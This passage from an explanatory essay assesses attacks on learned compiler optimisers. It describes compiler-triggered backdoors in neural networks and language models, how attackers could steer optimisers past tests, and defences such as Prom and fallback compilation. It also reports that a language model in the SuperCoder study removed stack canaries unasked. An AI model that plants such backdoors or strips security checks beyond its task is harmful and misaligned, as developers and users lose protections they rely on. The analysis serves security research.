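The nearest thing to a direct attack on a learned optimiser is a student poster by Jindal (2026), *Automated Adversarial Test Generation for Debugging Neural Compiler Optimizations*. Jindal's tool uses the optimiser's model to guide a search for small programs on which the optimiser fails. In preliminary tests on LLVM's learned inliner, it found 3.2 times as many failures as random testing, with programs 67% smaller on average. This is decent evidence that someone can deliberately find source code the inliner handles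 badly. But the tool is meant for debugging, a "failure" may just be slow code, and the poster's abstract reports no security flaws.

Learned optimisers also make mistakes on unfamiliar code without any attacker. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) studies 13 models, most of which make optimisation decisions such as how to vectorise a loop. It describes such models as fragile because a new processor or code pattern can make their decisions less accurate. So the first condition is probably the easiest of the four to meet.

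### Turning a bad decision into a flaw

An attacker who steered a learned inliner would still need later passes to introduce the vulnerability. For example, a patch might make small changes to a function that wipes a key, leading the inliner to copy the function into its caller. Dead store elimination could then remove the wipe, as it did in the Linux kernel's SHA-256 code, so only the attacker's influence over the inlining decision would be new.

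This failure would take several steps, but it would not need a compiler bug or undefined behaviour in the source. It is an inference, because no experiment has combined the steps with a learned inliner. An attacker could also target a system that chooses the order of passes, by writing source that leads it to a sequence that triggers an existing miscompilation bug.

Language models that rewrite programs can meet the second condition without an attacker. In the SuperCoder study, Claude Opus 4 removed stack canaries without being asked to. It is unknown whether crafted source could make such removals more frequent or cause the model to remove a particular check.

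### Passing the checks and reaching the flaw

An attacker who contributes to an open-source project can read its tests, and may be able to add some. The attacker can then aim for a flaw that the tests don't exercise, which is much more likely to go undetected than a random mistake. When an optimiser produces several versions and keeps the fastest one that passes, the flawed version must also be the fastest of those that pass. Deleting a check helps because the code then does less work.

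Scanning the output for known weaknesses would stop some attacks. In the experiment with insecure comments, Munir and colleagues found that their best single detector missed roughly a third of the vulnerable completions, and ordinary static analysers missed many more. An optimiser should do better, because it can compare the output with the original program and look for protections that have disappeared. Formal checks stop many wrong rewrites but, as explained earlier, they accept rewrites that introduce leaks.

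How easily an attacker could exploit the flaw depends on what the optimiser did. If it deleted an overflow check, the attacker may need only the right input. If it removed a stack canary or the code that wipes secrets from memory, the attacker also needs a memory bug. If it introduced a timing leak, the attacker must be able to measure the timing.

The altered sudo and photo editor met this condition with ordinary compilers. Published tests of learned optimisers mostly measure size, speed or correctness, often on benchmarks and contest programs that don't involve an attacker.

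### Neural networks that change when compiled

The closest complete demonstrations involve deep-learning compilers, which turn a neural network into fast code for a particular processor. These compilers are conventional programs written by people. They take a neural network as input, whereas a learned optimiser uses one as part of the compiler.

The attacks exploit rounding. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has room for only about seven decimal digits, so a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, and the order of operations can affect the answer. For example, 16,777,217 has no exact 32-bit floating-point representation, so

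(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, but

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218.

Deep-learning compilers reorder and combine operations for speed. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, the paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced the attack, gives the example of a small network that computes ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. The compiler works out the constants in advance and produces 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but their results can differ slightly on a computer. When the researchers compared three ordinary networks with their compiled versions on 100 random inputs each, the outputs differed by less than about one part in a million, and the networks' final answers never changed.

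Chen and colleagues then built networks for which the difference did matter. Write *M* for the original network, *C* for the compiled one, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, and *x* ⊕ *t* for the same image with a small pattern, the trigger, added in one corner. The attacker wants

*M*(*x*) = *y*,  *M*(*x* ⊕ *t*) = *y*,  *C*(*x*) = *y*,  *C*(*x* ⊕ *t*) = *y*\*,

where *y*\* is a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Only the compiled network should respond to the trigger.

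The attack uses the network's activation functions, which typically pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a triggered image produces the value 5 at some point in the original network and 5.000001 in the compiled one. If the attacker makes the network subtract 5 there, the original passes on 0 and the compiled version passes on 0.000001. The attacker trains the later layers to turn that tiny positive value into the wrong label.

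The attack worked on six image-recognition networks with three unmodified compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU. In every combination, at least 96% of triggered images received the attacker's label after compilation. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four tools for detecting hidden triggers found nothing unusual. On images without the trigger, the original and compiled networks agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so a developer who tested the compiled network on such images would not have noticed the attack.

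In another test, the researchers aimed the attack at a single combination of compiler and processor. It succeeded on 99.79% of triggered images with that combination and stayed at chance level with the other five.

Retraining on clean data reduced the attack's success rate on three networks from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, which was still above chance. Formal verification is difficult to apply here because rounding differences are usually not errors in the compiler's logic.

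### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental triggers in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They adjusted an input until a model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, then checked whether compilation changed which one scored higher. If it did, they replaced less important parts of the input with random values until only the parts needed for the change remained. In 31 of the models, they found triggers that worked at least 80% of the time.

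This result is good evidence that compilation can change the answers of widely used models, but not that those models contain useful backdoors. Any model that chooses between answers will have inputs where two of them nearly tie, and a tiny change can then affect which one it chooses. The triggers also covered much of the image, and this search gives an attacker less control over the wrong answer than planting a trigger does.

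### The same attack on language models

In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*. They tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families on choosing software tools, judging the safety of physical actions, judging medical treatments, and classifying film reviews. One of their attacks needs no trigger and targets inputs chosen in advance. It alters the model so that the right and wrong answers to such an input are almost tied, and the compiler's rounding then determines which one the model gives.

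Their broader attack uses one trigger for many inputs. When the models were compiled with Inductor, PyTorch's main compiler, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on average, ranging from 70% to 100%. Without compilation, the models answered correctly on about 93% of inputs that contained the trigger. A developer who tested a model only before compiling it for use could therefore miss the problem.

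The attack would be harder to use than these figures suggest, because the trigger is a set of numbers inserted into the model's internal representation of the text. Someone who can only type messages to the model could not supply it directly. The models were also small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The attack's success rate with CUDAGraphs, another of PyTorch's compilation methods, is less clear. The paper's text gives an average of about 74%, but the figures in its main table average about 61%, and a separate table for the smallest Llama model alone gives 34%. The result for Inductor is therefore much better supported than any claim that the attack transfers to other methods.

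Both studies show that an attacker can base an entire attack on a side effect of optimisation that compiler developers regard as harmless. This makes a similar attack on a learned optimiser more plausible, but neither study tested whether source code can steer a model's optimisation decisions.

They could matter more directly if the attacker supplied the optimiser's model. Developers might build a rewriting tool on a downloaded open model, as Wei and colleagues did for SuperCoder, and compile that model to make it faster. A hidden trigger could then make the tool misbehave on source code containing a certain pattern. The attacker would need to compromise the model as well as write the source, and nobody has demonstrated this combination either.

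### How exposed each design is

The three main designs differ in how much an attacker could achieve by misleading the model.

| Design | How wrong output could get through | How a leak could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among existing transformations | The choice triggers a bug the compiler already has | Existing passes combine to cause one |
| Rewriting, checked by tests | The tests miss the error | The model writes one directly |
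| Rewriting, checked by proofs | The checker has a gap or a bug | The model writes one directly |

Optimisers that let a model rewrite code and then check the result with tests are the most exposed to this attack. The model can make almost any change, and an attacker who knows the tests can tell which insecure changes they would miss.

Which of the other two is safer depends on the flaw. A proof gives better protection against wrong output, because LLVM's passes have no such proofs and sometimes fail when run in unusual orders. For leaks, choosing among existing transformations is probably safer. A misled inliner can expose a secret only if later passes happen to make the other changes needed. A language model could delete a memory wipe or replace a mask with a branch in a single rewrite, and a refinement check would accept it.

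Another design keeps the model away from the attacker's source by having it write a rule or a pass in advance, which the compiler then applies as ordinary code. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, suggests that having the model generate transformation code may be the most robust approach. Crafted source could still exploit a mistake in that code, just as it can in a handwritten pass, but a comment in the source could not change how the finished rule behaves. People could also review the rule before anyone used it.

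### Fixed models and repeatable builds

Developers can make compilation with a learned optimiser fully repeatable by keeping the same version of the model, as *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (2024) notes for the learned inlining policies it studies. A reviewer can then rebuild a program with and without a suspicious patch and compare the results.

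Repeatable builds also help attackers, who can test thousands of variations in private with the same compiler and submit only one that works. A language model whose answers vary is harder to plan for, but a system that samples several rewrites and keeps the fastest gives the attacker several chances. In either case, updating the model might break the attack, much as updating Clang removed the sudo backdoor.

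### Falling back to the ordinary compiler

A learned optimiser can also leave difficult cases to the ordinary compiler. SuperCoder already keeps GCC's version when a rewrite fails its tests. Prom, a tool by Wang, Lenihan and Wang, checks whether a model's prediction is reliable before it is used. It sets aside some of the training examples and compares each new program with the most similar ones. A vote among several statistical tests then determines whether to accept the prediction. If it is rejected, the system can use another method.

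Across the 13 models, Prom caught an average of 96% of wrong predictions, with a false-alarm rate below 14%. It would probably stop some crude attacks, because code written to confuse a model often looks unusual. But the researchers designed it for natural changes in programs and hardware. An attacker who had a copy of Prom could keep editing the source until Prom accepted the wrong prediction, so it could catch a much smaller share of wrong predictions caused by deliberate attacks.

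Falling back also works only when something flags the decision as doubtful. An inlining choice that shrinks the program but exposes a key might score very well in a tool that evaluates models by program size.

### Easier ways to attack

An attacker would often have simpler options than fooling a neural network. To get a function inlined, a C programmer can mark it `always_inline`, which Clang and GCC follow even at `-O0`, according to Abusabha and colleagues. The programmer can also use `flatten` to request inlining of every call within a function. Both attributes often have legitimate uses in performance-sensitive code, so they would not necessarily raise suspicion. An attacker could also use a known compiler bug, as Tan and colleagues' agent did, or hide an ordinary mistake in a large patch.

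This is a strong argument against worrying much about attacks on learned inliners, since they would let an attacker do little that an attribute doesn't already allow. The argument is weaker for language models that rewrite whole programs. No attribute makes GCC delete a correctly written overflow guard, and the known-bug approach works only if the victim's compiler has the bug. A rewriting model that relied on tests could give an attacker a way to remove such a guard even if the source and the ordinary compiler were both correct.
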